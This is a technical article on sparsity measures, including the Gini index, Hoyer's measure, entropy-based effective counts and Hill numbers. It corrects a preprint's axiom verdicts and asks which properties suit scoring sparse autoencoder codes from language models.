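Goswami and colleagues change the index for a different reason. They apply it to networks, where the entries are the degrees of the nodes, meaning the number of connections each node has. In a ring of 1,000 nodes, every node has two connections, so the Gini index is 0. Yet the ring has only 1,000 of the 499,500 possible connections, and most people would call it a sparse network. The authors therefore replace the actual total of the degrees with the largest possible total. Their index works out as

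1 − (edge density) × (1 − G)

where the edge density is the fraction of possible connections that exist. The ring now scores 0.998.

This has the same form as the density identity, which suggests a simpler remedy. The ordinary Gini index can be applied to a list of all 499,500 possible connections, with a 1 for each that exists and a 0 for each that doesn't, and the result is also 0.998. The earlier score was low because it was computed from the degrees, which contain no zeros, so it could only measure how unequal they are.

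Fixing the reference total also makes the index fail Scaling and Cloning. For example, a ring of four nodes scores 0.33, and adding a copy of its degrees raises the score to 0.71. The authors say the index satisfies Bill Gates, but they dropped a minus sign. When the reference total is fixed, enlarging any degree lowers the index, which agrees with their own theorem that adding a connection makes a network less sparse.

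For networks with weighted connections, they suggest N times the largest entry as the reference total. The index then becomes 1 − (mean/maximum) × (1 − G). It satisfies Cloning, because neither factor changes when a copy of the vector is appended, although they say that Cloning fails for weighted networks too. It also satisfies Scaling and Robin Hood, and therefore all six properties.

### The Poisson and Bernoulli tests

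The first of Hurley and Rickard's two numerical tests checks whether scores settle as a sample grows. They drew the vectors from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 5, a distribution often used to describe counts of random events. They rescaled each measure to run from 0 to 1 so that all fifteen would fit on one plot.

The distribution determines the limits of the three measures that converged, which are about 0.249 for the Gini index, 0.087 for Hoyer's measure and 0 for kurtosis. Kurtosis is roughly 1.73/N here, but the rescaling makes it hard to see that its limit is 0.

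Several of the other measures, including L1, the tanh measure and the log measure, fell in an almost straight line because they are plain sums, and each new entry changes the total by about the same amount on average. Dividing them by N would have made them settle too, with L1 settling at −5. The number of zeros rose erratically because only about one draw in 148 from this distribution is zero. The test therefore mostly picks out measures that correct for length in some way.

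Testing whether a measure settles as a random sample grows is also a poor substitute for checking Cloning. Hoyer's measure and kurtosis settled but lack the property, while another measure has it, according to the preprint's own table, but did not settle. That measure compares the narrowest range containing a chosen fraction of the entries with the full range. Cloning changes neither range, but in a growing random sample the largest value keeps rising slowly, which widens the full range.

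The test vectors were also hardly sparse, since more than 99% of their entries were nonzero. The preprint plots Poisson distributions with means of 10, 15 and 30 as well and predicts that smaller means will give sparser distributions, but it reports scores only for a mean of 5. The Gini index fits this prediction, as its limit falls to about 0.10 at a mean of 30.

The second test used a Bernoulli distribution, in which each entry is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. All the nonzero entries are equal, so the Gini index is exactly the fraction of zeros, and its plot against p is a straight line apart from random variation. The L1 norm is k, the number of ones, so −L1 also gives a straight line. After rescaling, the two lines coincide, as do those for L0, the tanh measure and the log measure. The test therefore doesn't distinguish the Gini index, which has all six properties, from L1, which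 has only one.

Every score in this test depends only on k, so the plot shows only whether a measure rises with the number of zeros and how evenly. This is enough to identify a measure that falls instead, or one that rises as unevenly as kurtosis, but not to support the preprint's conclusion that the Gini index and Hoyer's measure outperform the rest in these experiments.

A more demanding test would keep k and the total fixed while making the nonzero entries increasingly unequal. For example, going from (2.5, 2.5, 0, 0) to (4, 1, 0, 0) leaves L0 at 2 and L1 at 5, but raises the Gini index from 0.50 to 0.65.

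## Entropy and effective counts

Suppose one entry of a vector holds half of the total magnitude and 1,000 equal entries share the rest. The Gini index implies an effective count of about 501 for this vector. Entropy leads to a family of effective counts, with a parameter that sets how much small entries matter. For the same vector, these counts range from 1,001 down to 2.

### From entropy to a count

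Applying Shannon entropy, the measure of unpredictability, to a vector means treating the amplitude shares π₁ to π_N as probabilities:

H = −(π₁ ln π₁ + … + π_N ln π_N)

Zero entries contribute nothing. Suppose someone cuts the total magnitude into tiny equal units and draws one at random. The entropy then measures how hard it is to guess which entry the unit came from. For (0, 1, 3, 5), the nonzero shares are 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9, and H is 0.244 + 0.366 + 0.327 = 0.937. (In base-2 logarithms this is 1.35 bits, the unit that description lengths use.)

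A vector with k equal nonzero entries has an entropy of ln k. The exponential of H is therefore the number of equal entries that would have the same entropy, which is 2.55 in the example. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Sparsity*, call this quantity the effective number of nonzeros and split it into two factors:

exp(H) = k × exp(−(ln k − H))

The second factor is 1 when the nonzero entries are equally large and shrinks as they become less equal. In the example it is 0.85, so the count is 3 × 0.85 = 2.55. The Gini count has the same form, with 0.70 as its second factor.

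Noise changes the effective count much less than it changes L0. Noise that turns (4, 1, 0, 0) into (4.02, 0.99, 0.01, 0.02) doubles L0 but raises the effective count only from 1.65 to 1.71. He et al. also claim that the count stays close to k whenever k entries hold nearly all of the magnitude. This is true only if those k entries are about equally large. In (4, 1, 0, 0), two entries hold all of the magnitude, but the count is 1.65 rather than 2.

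The effect of a tail can be worked out exactly. If M equal entries hold a fraction t of the total, and the remaining entries on their own have an effective count of D, the whole vector has a count of

exp(h) × D^(1 − t) × M^t

where h is the entropy of the split between t and 1 − t. For one large entry and 1,000 small ones that hold half of the total, this gives 2 × 1 × √1,000, or about 63. If the small entries hold only a tenth of the total, the count drops to 2.8. A tail therefore matters when it holds a sizeable share of the magnitude, and more so when it is long.

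He and colleagues support their measure with a theorem about recovering signals from noisy measurements. It bounds the distance between the k largest entries of two signals, given the energy in the tails. Entropy doesn't appear in the theorem, so the theorem supports disregarding small tails in general but gives no reason to prefer this particular count.

### Hill numbers

Ecologists have a similar problem when they count species. A forest may contain thirty species of tree, of which two make up nearly all the trees. Since the 1970s they have used a family of counts called Hill numbers, which depend on an order q:

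D_q = (π₁^q + … + π_N^q)^(1/(1 − q))

The exponent is undefined at q = 1, but D_q approaches the exponential of the Shannon entropy as q approaches 1. The logarithm of D_q is the Rényi entropy of order q. In *Unknown Sparsity in Compressed Sensing*, Lopes (2015) applied the whole family to signals, with entries in place of species, and called it "numerical sparsity". D_q is a power of the ratio of Lq to L1, except at orders 0, 1 and infinity, where it is a limit. Lopes remarks that researchers had mostly introduced such ratios ad hoc, and that entropy explains where they come from.

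A unit drawn at random from (0, 1, 3, 5) comes from the entry with a share of 1/9 one time in nine, the entry with 3/9 three times in nine, and the entry with 5/9 five times in nine. D_q is 1 divided by a typical value of this share, and q determines how that value is calculated. Order 2 uses the ordinary average, 35/81, which gives a count of 81/35, or 2.31. Order 1 uses the geometric mean, order 0 the harmonic mean, and infinite order the largest share. These values increase with q, so the counts decrease. The last column of the table is for the vector with 1,000 small entries that together hold half of the total.

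| Order q | Count | (0, 1, 3, 5) | (1, 1, 1, 6) | Long tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | L0 | 3 | 4 | 1,001 |
| 1/2 | (sum of √share)² | 2.74 | 3.30 | 532 |
| 1 | exp(entropy) | 2.55 | 2.73 | 63 |
| 2 | (L1/L2)² | 2.31 | 2.08 | 4.0 |
| infinite | L1/largest entry | 1.80 | 1.50 | 2 |

The first two vectors swap ranks at about q = 1.3. At lower orders (0, 1, 3, 5) is sparser because it has a zero, and at higher orders (1, 1, 1, 6) is sparser because its largest entry is bigger. Neither vector majorises the other, so different orders can legitimately rank them differently.

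A specific task can determine which order to use. Compressed sensing is the recovery of a signal from far fewer measurements than it has entries. Lopes shows that the relative error of a standard recovery method depends on (L1/L2)², which is a good reason to use order 2 there. Without such a result, a user has to choose the order by deciding how much small entries should count.

### The preprint's verdicts on entropy

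Hurley and Rickard report that Shannon entropy satisfies none of the six properties. Their formula, H_S, is twice the entropy of the energy shares, with no minus sign in front. Entropy rises as magnitude spreads out, so H_S rises when a sparsity score should fall. On the standard Robin Hood pair, it goes from 1.38 for (0, 1, 3, 5) to 1.93 for (0, 2, 3, 4).

The missing minus sign looks like an oversight. Hurley and Rickard say that they negated measures where necessary, and they describe H_S as a measure of "diversity". *A survey of uncertainty principles and some signal processing applications* (2012) obtains sparse representations by minimising Rényi entropies, and *Entropy-Based Learning of Sensing Matrices* (2019) equates lower entropy with higher sparsity. The preprint's experiment with ones and zeros also pointed to the problem, since Hurley and Rickard singled out H_S for not rising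 with the proportion of zeros.

They also remark that, oddly, their two versions of Shannon entropy favour entries with a nonzero value below 1. A single term −π ln π is largest at a share of about 0.37. But the shares add up to 1, so no share can change on its own, and the sum of the terms is largest when all the shares are equal.

Hurley and Rickard are wrong that H_S fails Scaling, whichever sign H_S is given. Their counterexample is (0, 1, 3, 5) and (0, 2, 6, 10), but both vectors have energy shares of 0, 1/35, 9/35 and 25/35, so H_S is 1.38 for both.

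The negative entropy of the amplitude shares satisfies four of the six properties. Scaling holds because the shares don't depend on scale. Robin Hood holds because −π ln π is strictly concave, so moving magnitude from a larger entry to a smaller one always raises the entropy and lowers the score. Rising Tide and Bill Gates follow from Scaling and Robin Hood. Cloning fails because appending a copy of the vector adds ln 2 to the entropy, and Babies fails because appending a zero leaves the entropy unchanged.

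Under the Bill Gates axiom, one entry grows while the others stay fixed. The entropy starts to fall once that entry's amplitude share exceeds 1 divided by the effective count. If the 1 in (0, 1, 3, 5) grows, this turning point comes when the entry reaches 4.13. The turning point is 4.25 for order 2, and therefore for Hoyer's measure, and it rises to 5 as the order goes to infinity.

Pastor and colleagues reverse the inequalities for entropy and then mark the Shannon, Rényi and Tsallis entropies as satisfying all six properties. The Tsallis entropy is a function of the same sum of powers as the Rényi entropy. For Cloning, they interpret replication as observing the same process for longer, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, whereas appending a copy of a vector doubles the number of possible outcomes. Their result for Babies conflicts with a lemma in the same article, which proves that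 appending a zero leaves their general entropy function unchanged.

As with L2/L1, the abstract of the journal article doesn't reveal whether Hurley and Rickard corrected the sign or the verdict on Scaling.

The preprint's second version of Shannon entropy, H_S′, is −Σ c ln c², which uses magnitudes in place of shares. It fails all six properties, as Hurley and Rickard report. With its sign reversed, it satisfies Robin Hood and Bill Gates, but it still depends on scale. He et al. use a similar sum to avoid dividing by the L1 norm, which ties all the entries together and makes optimisation harder. They say that the sum preserves scale invariance, but their formula relating it to the entropy contains the L1 norm divided by a fixed bound on the magnitudes, so the sum changes when the vector is rescaled.

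### Dividing by the length

Hill numbers are absolute measures, like L0. Appending a copy of a vector halves every share and doubles the number of entries, which doubles D_q at every order. Appending a zero leaves D_q as it was. Dividing by N turns the count into an effective density and makes both properties hold. For order 1 and (0, 1, 3, 5):

| Quantity | (0, 1, 3, 5) | copy appended | zero appended |
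|---|---|---|---|
| D₁ | 2.55 | 5.10 | 2.55 |
| D₁/N | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

−D_q/N satisfies all six properties at every positive, finite order. Scaling and Cloning are clear from the formula. For Robin Hood, *Sparse Signal Recovery via Generalized Entropy Functions Minimization* (2017) cites the necessary facts: Rényi entropy is strictly concave for orders between 0 and 1 and strictly Schur-concave above 1, and Shannon entropy, the order-1 case, is strictly concave. A transfer therefore always raises the count and lowers the score. The other three properties follow from these.

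At order 0, the score is the negative of the density, which fails Robin Hood, Rising Tide and Bill Gates. At infinite order, it is the max-sparsity of Pastor and colleagues, which fails only Robin Hood. For example, moving 0.5 from the 3 to the 1 in (0, 1, 3, 5) changes neither the total nor the largest entry, so the score stays the same.

For orders above 1, this result was already implicit in the journal abstract, because D_q/N can be written in terms of power means:

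D_q/N = (M₁/M_q)^(q/(q − 1))

At a given order q above 1, it therefore ranks vectors exactly as the pq-mean does with p = 1 and the same q. For orders below 1, the exponents are q and 1. Diao and colleagues used one such pair, 0.5 and 1. Order 1 is the limit as both exponents approach 1. The Theil index, used in economics, is closely related to the order-1 case and equals ln N − H, which is 0.45 for (0, 1, 3, 5).

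The six properties therefore don't single out one measure. The Gini index has them, and so do infinitely many effective densities, which don't all rank pairs such as (0, 1, 3, 5) and (1, 1, 1, 6) in the same order. Averaging any two of these measures gives another with all six properties. *On Rank Graduation Metrics for High Dimensional Ordinal Data* (2025) describes a further family, built from the Lorenz curve and its mirror image, and derives Bill Gates and Babies from the other four properties. The limiting member of that family compares the totals of the larger and smaller halves of the entries. A transfer within one half doesn't change either total, so this limit lacks strict Robin Hood, much as the infinite Hill order does.

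The properties rule out many candidate sparsity measures. According to *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective*, the gap between the largest and smallest entry satisfies only two of them, Cloning and Bill Gates. Researchers use this gap to measure how unequally an algorithm treats different groups.

### Amplitude or energy

All the counts above use amplitude shares, but the same formulas work with energy shares, which signal processing has long used. Lopes credits Coifman and Wickerhauser with proposing the exponential entropy of energy shares as an "effective dimension" in 1992, in early work on wavelets. He and colleagues use "energy" loosely, repeatedly describing their count as a measure of how energy is distributed, though they compute it from amplitudes.

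Energy shares give lower counts. For (0, 1, 3, 5), the exponential entropy is 2.00 with energy shares and 2.55 with amplitude shares. With energy shares, the entropy also fails the Robin Hood property. The transfer from (0.3, 1, 2) to (0.31, 0.99, 2), on which kurtosis also fails, should raise the entropy but lowers it from 0.58043 to 0.58040. Making the two smaller entries more alike raises the entropy. But the transfer also reduces their combined energy from 1.090 to 1.076, so the unchanged entry, 2, now holds 78.8% of the energy instead of 78.6%, which lowers the entropy by slightly more.

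The failure can be larger. Changing (10, 1, 0) to (10, 0.6, 0.4) is a proper Robin Hood transfer that adds an active entry. It raises the amplitude count from 1.36 to 1.44 but lowers the energy count from 1.06 to 1.04.

With energy shares, the Hill number of order q is a power of the ratio of L2q to L2. A ratio of two norms has Robin Hood only if its exponents lie on opposite sides of 1 or one of them equals 1, so 2q can be at most 1. Energy counts of positive order therefore have the property up to order 1/2 and lose it above that. Two of these counts are familiar:

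- At order 1/2, the energy count is (L1/L2)², the same as the amplitude count of order 2.
- At order 2, it is (L2/L4)⁴, or 1 divided by kurtosis. Lopes mentions this ratio too, but says that it comes from shares based on the square roots of the magnitudes, when it actually comes from their squares.

Whether the failure is a defect depends on whether the Robin Hood axiom should transfer magnitude, as printed, or energy. Transferring energy would reverse some of the results. Every energy count of positive, finite order would satisfy the axiom, but the amplitude entropy would not. For example, in a vector with entries of 4 and 1 and a hundred entries of 0.05, moving 3 units of energy from the 4 to the 1 changes them to 3.61 and 2. This makes the two entries more alike, but it also raises their combined magnitude from 5 to 5.61, which reduces the small entries' share of the total amplitude. The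 amplitude count therefore falls from 25.7 to 24.7, although it should rise.

A ratio of norms satisfies both the amplitude and energy versions of the transfer property when one exponent is at most 1 and the other is at least 2. The ratio (L1/L2)² meets these conditions with exponents of exactly 1 and 2. It is also the only count in both families apart from L0, which is the order-0 count for either kind of share. Someone who wants a transfer property but can't decide between amplitude and energy can therefore use (L1/L2)², or Hoyer's measure if all the vectors have the same number of entries.

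### Gaussian entropy

The preprint's third entropy, H_G, is −Σ ln c². The entropy of independent Gaussian variables grows with the sum of the logarithms of their variances, so this formula already includes the minus sign that the other two lack. Hurley and Rickard say it satisfies Robin Hood and Rising Tide. Their proof for Robin Hood is correct when every entry is positive. But a single zero makes the score infinite, and it stays infinite after transfers among the other entries, so H_G fails Robin Hood even on the preprint's own test pair, (0, 1, 3, 5) and (0, 2, 3, 4). Nearly every sparse autoencoder code would get the same infinite score.

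### All the measures together

Two of the preprint's fifteen measures remain. One raises each nonzero entry to a negative power, sums the results and negates the sum. It satisfies only the Bill Gates criterion, as Hurley and Rickard report, because an entry's contribution shrinks as the entry grows.

The other, u_θ, finds the narrowest range that contains a fraction θ of the entries, divides it by the full range and subtracts the result from 1. Hurley and Rickard report that it satisfies Scaling, Cloning and Bill Gates, but it fails Bill Gates when enough entries are tied. In (0, 0, 3, 5) with θ = 0.5, the two zeros make up half of the entries, so the narrowest range is 0 and the score is 1, however large the 5 becomes. The same is true of any code in which zeros make up at least a fraction θ of the entries and at least two entries are nonzero.

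The table uses strict inequalities, excludes the zero vector, and exempts flat vectors from Rising Tide and one-hot vectors from Bill Gates. Verdicts in bold differ from the preprint's. The preprint doesn't test the measures or versions in the rows after the Gini index.

| Score | Robin Hood | Scaling | Rising Tide | Cloning | Bill Gates | Babies | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
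| number of zeros | no | yes | no | no | no | yes | |
| number of entries at or below ε | no | no | no | no | no | yes | |
| −L1 | no | no | yes | no | no | no | |
| −Lp, 0 < p < 1 | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | |
| L2/L1 | yes | yes | **yes** | no | yes | no | algebra error in the proof |
| −tanh sum | **only if b ≤ 1** | no | yes | no | no | no | proof omits a factor |
| −log sum | no | no | yes | no | no | no | |
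| kurtosis | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no | |
| u_θ | no | yes | no | yes | **not with enough ties** | no | score stuck at 1 |
| −sum of negative powers | no | no | no | no | yes | no | |
| H_G | **only without zeros** | no | yes | no | no | no | a zero makes the score infinite |
| H_S as printed | no | **yes** | no | no | no | no | energy shares don't depend on scale |
| H_S′ as printed | no | no | no | no | no | no | |
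| Hoyer's measure | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | **not for one-hot vectors** | maximum is 1 at every length |
| Gini index | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | |
| −H_S | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no | sign corrected |
| −H_S′ | yes | no | no | no | yes | no | sign corrected |
| −entropy of amplitude shares | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | sign corrected, amplitude for energy |
| −k | no | yes | no | no | no | no | counts nonzeros |
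| −k/N | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | divided by length |
| −L1/N | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes | divided by length |
| −Lp/N^(1/p), 0 < p < 1 | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | adjusted for length |
| N × kurtosis | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | adjusted for length |
| max-sparsity | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | new measure |
| pq-mean, 0 < p ≤ 1 < q | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | added in the journal article |
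| −D_q/N, 0 < q < ∞ | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | new measure |

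## Whether the six properties suit sparse autoencoder codes

To study a language model with a sparse autoencoder, a researcher must work out what each active latent stands for and can ignore the inactive ones. For this purpose, Babies and Cloning favor the wrong codes. Scaling is reasonable once the latents are in common units, and Robin Hood is reasonable if small activations matter less than large ones. Rising Tide and Bill Gates follow from Robin Hood and Scaling, but Bill Gates can mislead on tokens with extreme activations.

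### Babies and dead latents

Appending a zero to a code means adding a latent that doesn't fire on that token. Researchers call a latent dead if it never fires. A dead latent contributes nothing to any reconstruction, but under Babies, adding one makes every code sparser.

Large dictionaries can contain many dead latents. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three autoencoders on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. They counted a latent as dead if it did not activate over a sample of 10 million tokens.

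| Dictionary size | Dead | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 11.7 million |

All three dictionaries averaged fewer than 300 active latents per token. With 300 active latents, the density in the largest would be about 0.0009%. Deleting its dead latents would not change the reconstructions, but would raise the density to about 0.0026%. A relative measure based on density would therefore show a nearly threefold loss of sparsity from a harmless change.

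Dead latents also result partly from flaws in training. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes training changes that left few dead latents even in its largest dictionaries, of up to 16 million latents. A measure used to compare training methods shouldn't give a better score for dead latents.

Dividing by the number of live latents instead of N avoids the reward, but it requires a rule for which latents are live. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, require a latent to fire on roughly one token in a thousand, which is much stricter than one token in 10 million. By their rule, 5,098 of the 14,336 latents in an autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B are live. With 64 active latents, the density is 0.45% over the whole dictionary and 1.26% over the live latents.

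The gap can be much wider. In a synthetic test with strongly overlapping directions, Chaudhry and colleagues found that TopK autoencoders, which keep only the k largest latents, lost over 95% of their 1,024 latents. A code with 16 active latents, matching the 16 active features in each test sample, would have a density of 1.6% over the whole dictionary but more than 31% over the surviving latents.

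A single code isn't enough to tell which latents are dead, because a dead latent and one that fires only on other tokens are both zero. Finding the dead ones takes many tokens, so a count of dead latents should be reported separately, alongside the sparsity score.

### Cloning and the latents to inspect

Cloning requires the score to stay the same when every latent gets a duplicate that fires with it, even though this doubles the number of active latents someone has to look up.

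The problem can also arise without exact duplicates, for example between two codes from dictionaries of different sizes, each with equally large active latents. Their k values are ordinary, since *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) gives 32, 64 and 128 as typical for TopK autoencoders.

| | Smaller dictionary | Larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| N | 16,384 | 65,536 |
| k | 64 | 128 |
| density | 0.39% | 0.20% |
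| Gini index | 0.9961 | 0.9980 |
| Hoyer's measure | 0.945 | 0.960 |

Both measures give the code from the larger dictionary a higher sparsity score, although twice as many of its latents fire. Any measure that satisfies Cloning, Babies and Scaling must do the same. Appending a copy of the code from the smaller dictionary gives 128 active latents out of 32,768, and the score doesn't change under Cloning. Appending 32,768 zeros then gives 128 out of 65,536, and the score rises under Babies. Under Scaling, multiplying all the activations by the same positive constant doesn't change the score.

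Hoyer's measure does not satisfy Cloning, but this helps very little. Its score falls from 0.945 to 0.943 when the copy is appended, and the added zeros then raise it to 0.960. A code in the larger dictionary could have up to 226 equal active latents and still score higher than the code with 64 in the smaller dictionary. Under the Gini index, the limit is 255, and a code with 256 ties.

### Questions about the whole dictionary

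Relative measures do suit questions about how much of a dictionary is in use. The density k/N, averaged over many tokens, equals the average firing rate of a latent. If the two codes above are typical of their autoencoders, the average latent fires on one token in 256 in the smaller dictionary and one in 512 in the larger. The latents in the larger dictionary are therefore more selective on average. Someone who wants each latent to respond to a narrow range of inputs may care more about this selectivity than about k. Dead latents also lower the average, so the comparison should leave them out.

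A relative measure also makes sense for a different vector, which lists how often each latent fires over a whole dataset. Chaudhry and colleagues compute the Gini index and entropy of these usage statistics. Here a high Gini index means that a few latents account for most of the firing, which is usually a bad sign. Babies is appropriate for this vector because adding dead latents makes the use of the dictionary more uneven.

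Hurley and Rickard's sampling argument for Cloning doesn't carry over well to the codes themselves, because the latents of a larger dictionary are not further draws from the distribution that produced those of the smaller one. Under TopK, for example, k can stay at 64 while N quadruples, so the distribution of activations changes with N.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports an earlier finding that, when a dictionary doubles in size, only a third of the latents in the larger one represent new concepts. The others represent concepts similar to those in the smaller dictionary, but more sparsely. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) counts a latent as new if its decoder direction differs sufficiently from every decoder direction in the smaller dictionary.

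Storage is also a poor reason to choose a relative measure. Identifying one latent takes 14 bits in a dictionary of 16,384 and 16 bits in one of 65,536. Adding unused latents therefore makes a code take slightly more bits to store, even though it makes the code sparser under Babies.

### Two replacement requirements

For someone who inspects active latents, two other requirements fit better. They apply to a count D, which falls as the code gets sparser:

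- **Added zeros change nothing.** D(c, 0) = D(c).
- **Copies multiply the count.** D(c, c) = 2D(c), and m copies give m × D(c).

L0, the exponential entropy, (L1/L2)² and the Gini count N(1 − G) all meet both requirements. Under any of these counts, the codes in the table above score 64 and 128, so the code from the smaller dictionary is sparser. Adding or deleting dead latents doesn't change the scores.

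Together with Robin Hood and Scaling, the two requirements also tie the count to the number of active latents. Suppose a one-hot code has a count of 1. A code with k equal active latents is k copies of a single entry, so its count must be k. If the active latents are unequal, Robin Hood transfers can make them equal, and each transfer raises the count, so the original count is below k. Gathering all the magnitude into one latent lowers the count to 1. Every code with k active latents therefore has a count between 1 and k, and only equal activations reach k.

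The count still depends on how the autoencoder was trained. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tested this on small networks with 64 hidden neurons, using dictionaries from half to 16 times that size. As the dictionary grew, the number of features levelled off with a moderate L1 penalty but kept growing at every size tested with a weak one. The paper attributes this continued growth to the autoencoder splitting single features into spurious finer ones. It concludes that comparisons are valid between networks analysed under identical settings. Those settings include N, so dividing the count by N does not change any ranking.

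### Scaling and decoder lengths

The Scaling property only covers multiplying the whole code by one factor, but in a sparse autoencoder each latent can be rescaled separately. Dividing a latent by 4 and multiplying its decoder direction by 4 leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Doing this to the largest entry of (4, 1, 0, 0) gives (1, 1, 0, 0), which raises (L1/L2)² from 1.47 to 2. This change in the score is an artefact of the latent's units.

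Any measure that satisfies strict Robin Hood and Scaling can change when latents are rescaled by separate factors. For a single token, this rescaling can turn any set of positive activations into any other on the same latents, so a measure unaffected by it can depend only on which latents are nonzero. L0 is unaffected, which is an advantage when nobody has standardised the decoder.

The remedies for L1 also work here. One is to multiply each latent by the length of its decoder direction. The product is the length of the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction, and it doesn't depend on how the autoencoder divides that length between the latent and the direction. Templeton and colleagues define a feature's activation as this product. Delisle and Tan instead keep every decoder direction at length 1 during training.

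Multiplying all the inputs by the same factor does not change the score from a measure that satisfies Scaling, provided the autoencoder's constants are rescaled along with the inputs. Templeton and colleagues, for example, multiply every activation vector by one number, chosen so that the average squared length equals the number of entries in a vector. An L1 penalty weight, unlike the score, can be interpreted only relative to this choice.

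Rescaling the inputs of a trained autoencoder can change which latents fire, because the constants in its encoder stay fixed. Suppose two latents have encoder inputs of 1 and 0.4, and the encoder subtracts 0.5 from each and sets negative results to 0. Their values are 0.5 and 0. Doubling the inputs changes the values to 1.5 and 0.3, so the second latent also fires. The new code isn't a multiple of the old one, so Scaling doesn't determine how their scores should compare.

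Scaling also discards information about how strongly a latent fires relative to its usual range. Templeton and colleagues found that the strongest activations of a Golden Gate Bridge latent were nearly all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones included similar bridges, other monuments and tourist attractions. Two codes with the same shares can therefore differ in how easy they are to interpret if the latents in one all fire weakly. This is a reason to report typical activation strengths separately, since an absolute total such as L1 wouldn't show which latents were weak for their range.

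### Overlapping decoder directions

Once every direction has length 1, it is tempting to treat a latent's energy share as its share of the reconstruction. This works only if the active directions are orthogonal, meaning at right angles to each other. For two latents with values z₁ and z₂, the squared length of their combined contribution is

z₁² + z₂² + 2z₁z₂ × cos(angle between their directions)

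Energy shares leave out the term for overlap between directions. If two latents each have a value of 1, the sum of squares is 2, but the actual energy is 4 when their directions coincide, 2 when they are orthogonal and 1 when they are 120 degrees apart. A dictionary's 16,384 directions can't all be orthogonal in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

Delisle and Tan construct a more extreme case. They take a vector of length 1 and reconstruct it with two latents whose directions lie at the same angle on either side of it. The parts that point sideways cancel, and the parts that point along the vector add up. If each direction is about 84 degrees from the vector, only a tenth of its length points the right way, so each latent needs a value of 5. Removing latents has these effects:

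| Latents removed | Squared error |
|---|---|
| neither | 0 |
| either one | 25 |
| both | 1 |

The latents' squares sum to 50, while the reconstruction has an energy of 1. Each latent has an energy share of one half, but most of the total cancels in the reconstruction. A single latent pointing along the vector would give the same reconstruction with a value of 1.

The same construction shows why magnitudes, which L0 ignores, can be useful. Delisle and Tan prove that when directions have length 1, the sum of the latents is at least the length of the vector they reconstruct, with equality only when every active latent points exactly along that vector. In the example, L1 is 10 for a vector of length 1, which reveals the cancellation, while L0 is 2 at any angle.

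Such cancellation also happens in trained autoencoders. In many language models, a few huge values make the activation vectors vary mostly along one direction, the first principal component (PC1). For latents that lean towards PC1, Delisle and Tan added up the energies of the parts perpendicular to PC1 and divided the total by the energy of the parts' vector sum. The ratio was 1.93 in Gemma-2-9B and 456.6 in Qwen-2.5-7B, compared with 0.89 to 0.99 for random sets of the same number of latents. Energy shares may therefore be a fair approximation for most latents, but they can be badly wrong for a group whose parts cancel.

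Amplitude shares have a related limitation because they are fractions of the sum of the contributions' lengths, which exceeds the reconstruction's length even when the directions are orthogonal. Projecting each contribution onto the reconstruction gives amounts that add up to the reconstruction's length, but some can be negative, and none of the sparsity measures here accepts negative shares.

### Rising Tide and Bill Gates in a code

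Taken literally, Rising Tide is about adding a positive constant to every entry of a code. This hardly ever happens, because it would make all 16,384 latents fire.

A more realistic version adds the same amount to every constant in a ReLU encoder, which sets negative values to zero. Active latents then grow by that amount, and some that were just below zero begin to fire. For any measure with Robin Hood and Scaling, the sparsity score can't rise, and it falls unless the active latents were already equal and no new ones fire. L0 changes only if new latents fire. The property is therefore sensible but adds little to Robin Hood and Scaling when comparing codes.

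The Bill Gates property matters more in practice because some tokens do have one enormous component. Suppose one latent with a value of 1,000 reconstructs that component, and 63 other latents with values of 1 represent everything else about the token. L0 is 64, but the exponential entropy is 1.6 and (L1/L2)² is 1.1. Under the Bill Gates property, the code counts as even sparser if the largest latent grows further, although the other 63 still need explaining.

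Among ten autoencoders for different language models, Delisle and Tan found that four had exactly one latent closely aligned with PC1, one had two, and five had none. Many partly aligned latents together represented the PC1 component, either in place of a closely aligned latent or alongside one. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active latents were at least slightly aligned with PC1 in the autoencoders for three of the models. If these latents had about equal values, an effective count would be close to 64 even though the token's activation vector lies mostly along one direction.

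A low or high effective count on these tokens may therefore reflect how the autoencoder builds PC1 rather than how many concepts each token involves. Delisle and Tan address this by removing the PC1 component before training and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards, so the code covers only what remains. For an existing autoencoder, scoring tokens with massive activations separately would at least keep them from distorting the average.

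### Robin Hood and small activations

A Robin Hood transfer moves magnitude between latents, which generally changes the reconstruction, so the result is rarely another code for the same token. The Robin Hood property matters when comparing codes from different tokens or autoencoders.

Consider two codes in a dictionary of 16,384, with decoder directions of length 1:

- Code A has 32 latents at 1.
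- Code B has 8 latents at 1 and 56 at 0.05.

Robin Hood requires B, whose total is 10.8, to be sparser than a code with the same total spread equally over 64 latents, whereas L0 is 64 for both. Ranking B as sparser seems right if the large activations explain most of what the code does.

Robin Hood and Scaling do not determine whether A or B is sparser, because neither code majorises the other. After rescaling to equal totals, the eight largest latents hold 25% of the magnitude in A and 74% in B, but the 32 largest hold 100% in A and 85% in B.

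| Count | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 32 | 64 |
| Hill number of order 1/2 | 32 | 39.0 |
| Gini count | 32 | 24.6 |
| exponential entropy | 32 | 23.5 |
| (L1/L2)² | 32 | 14.3 |

B is less sparse by L0 and the Hill number of order 1/2, and sparser by the other three measures. The ranking by Hill number reverses at an order of about 0.68. A measure that satisfies Robin Hood can therefore rank either code as sparser, and the choice of measure depends on how much the 56 small activations matter.

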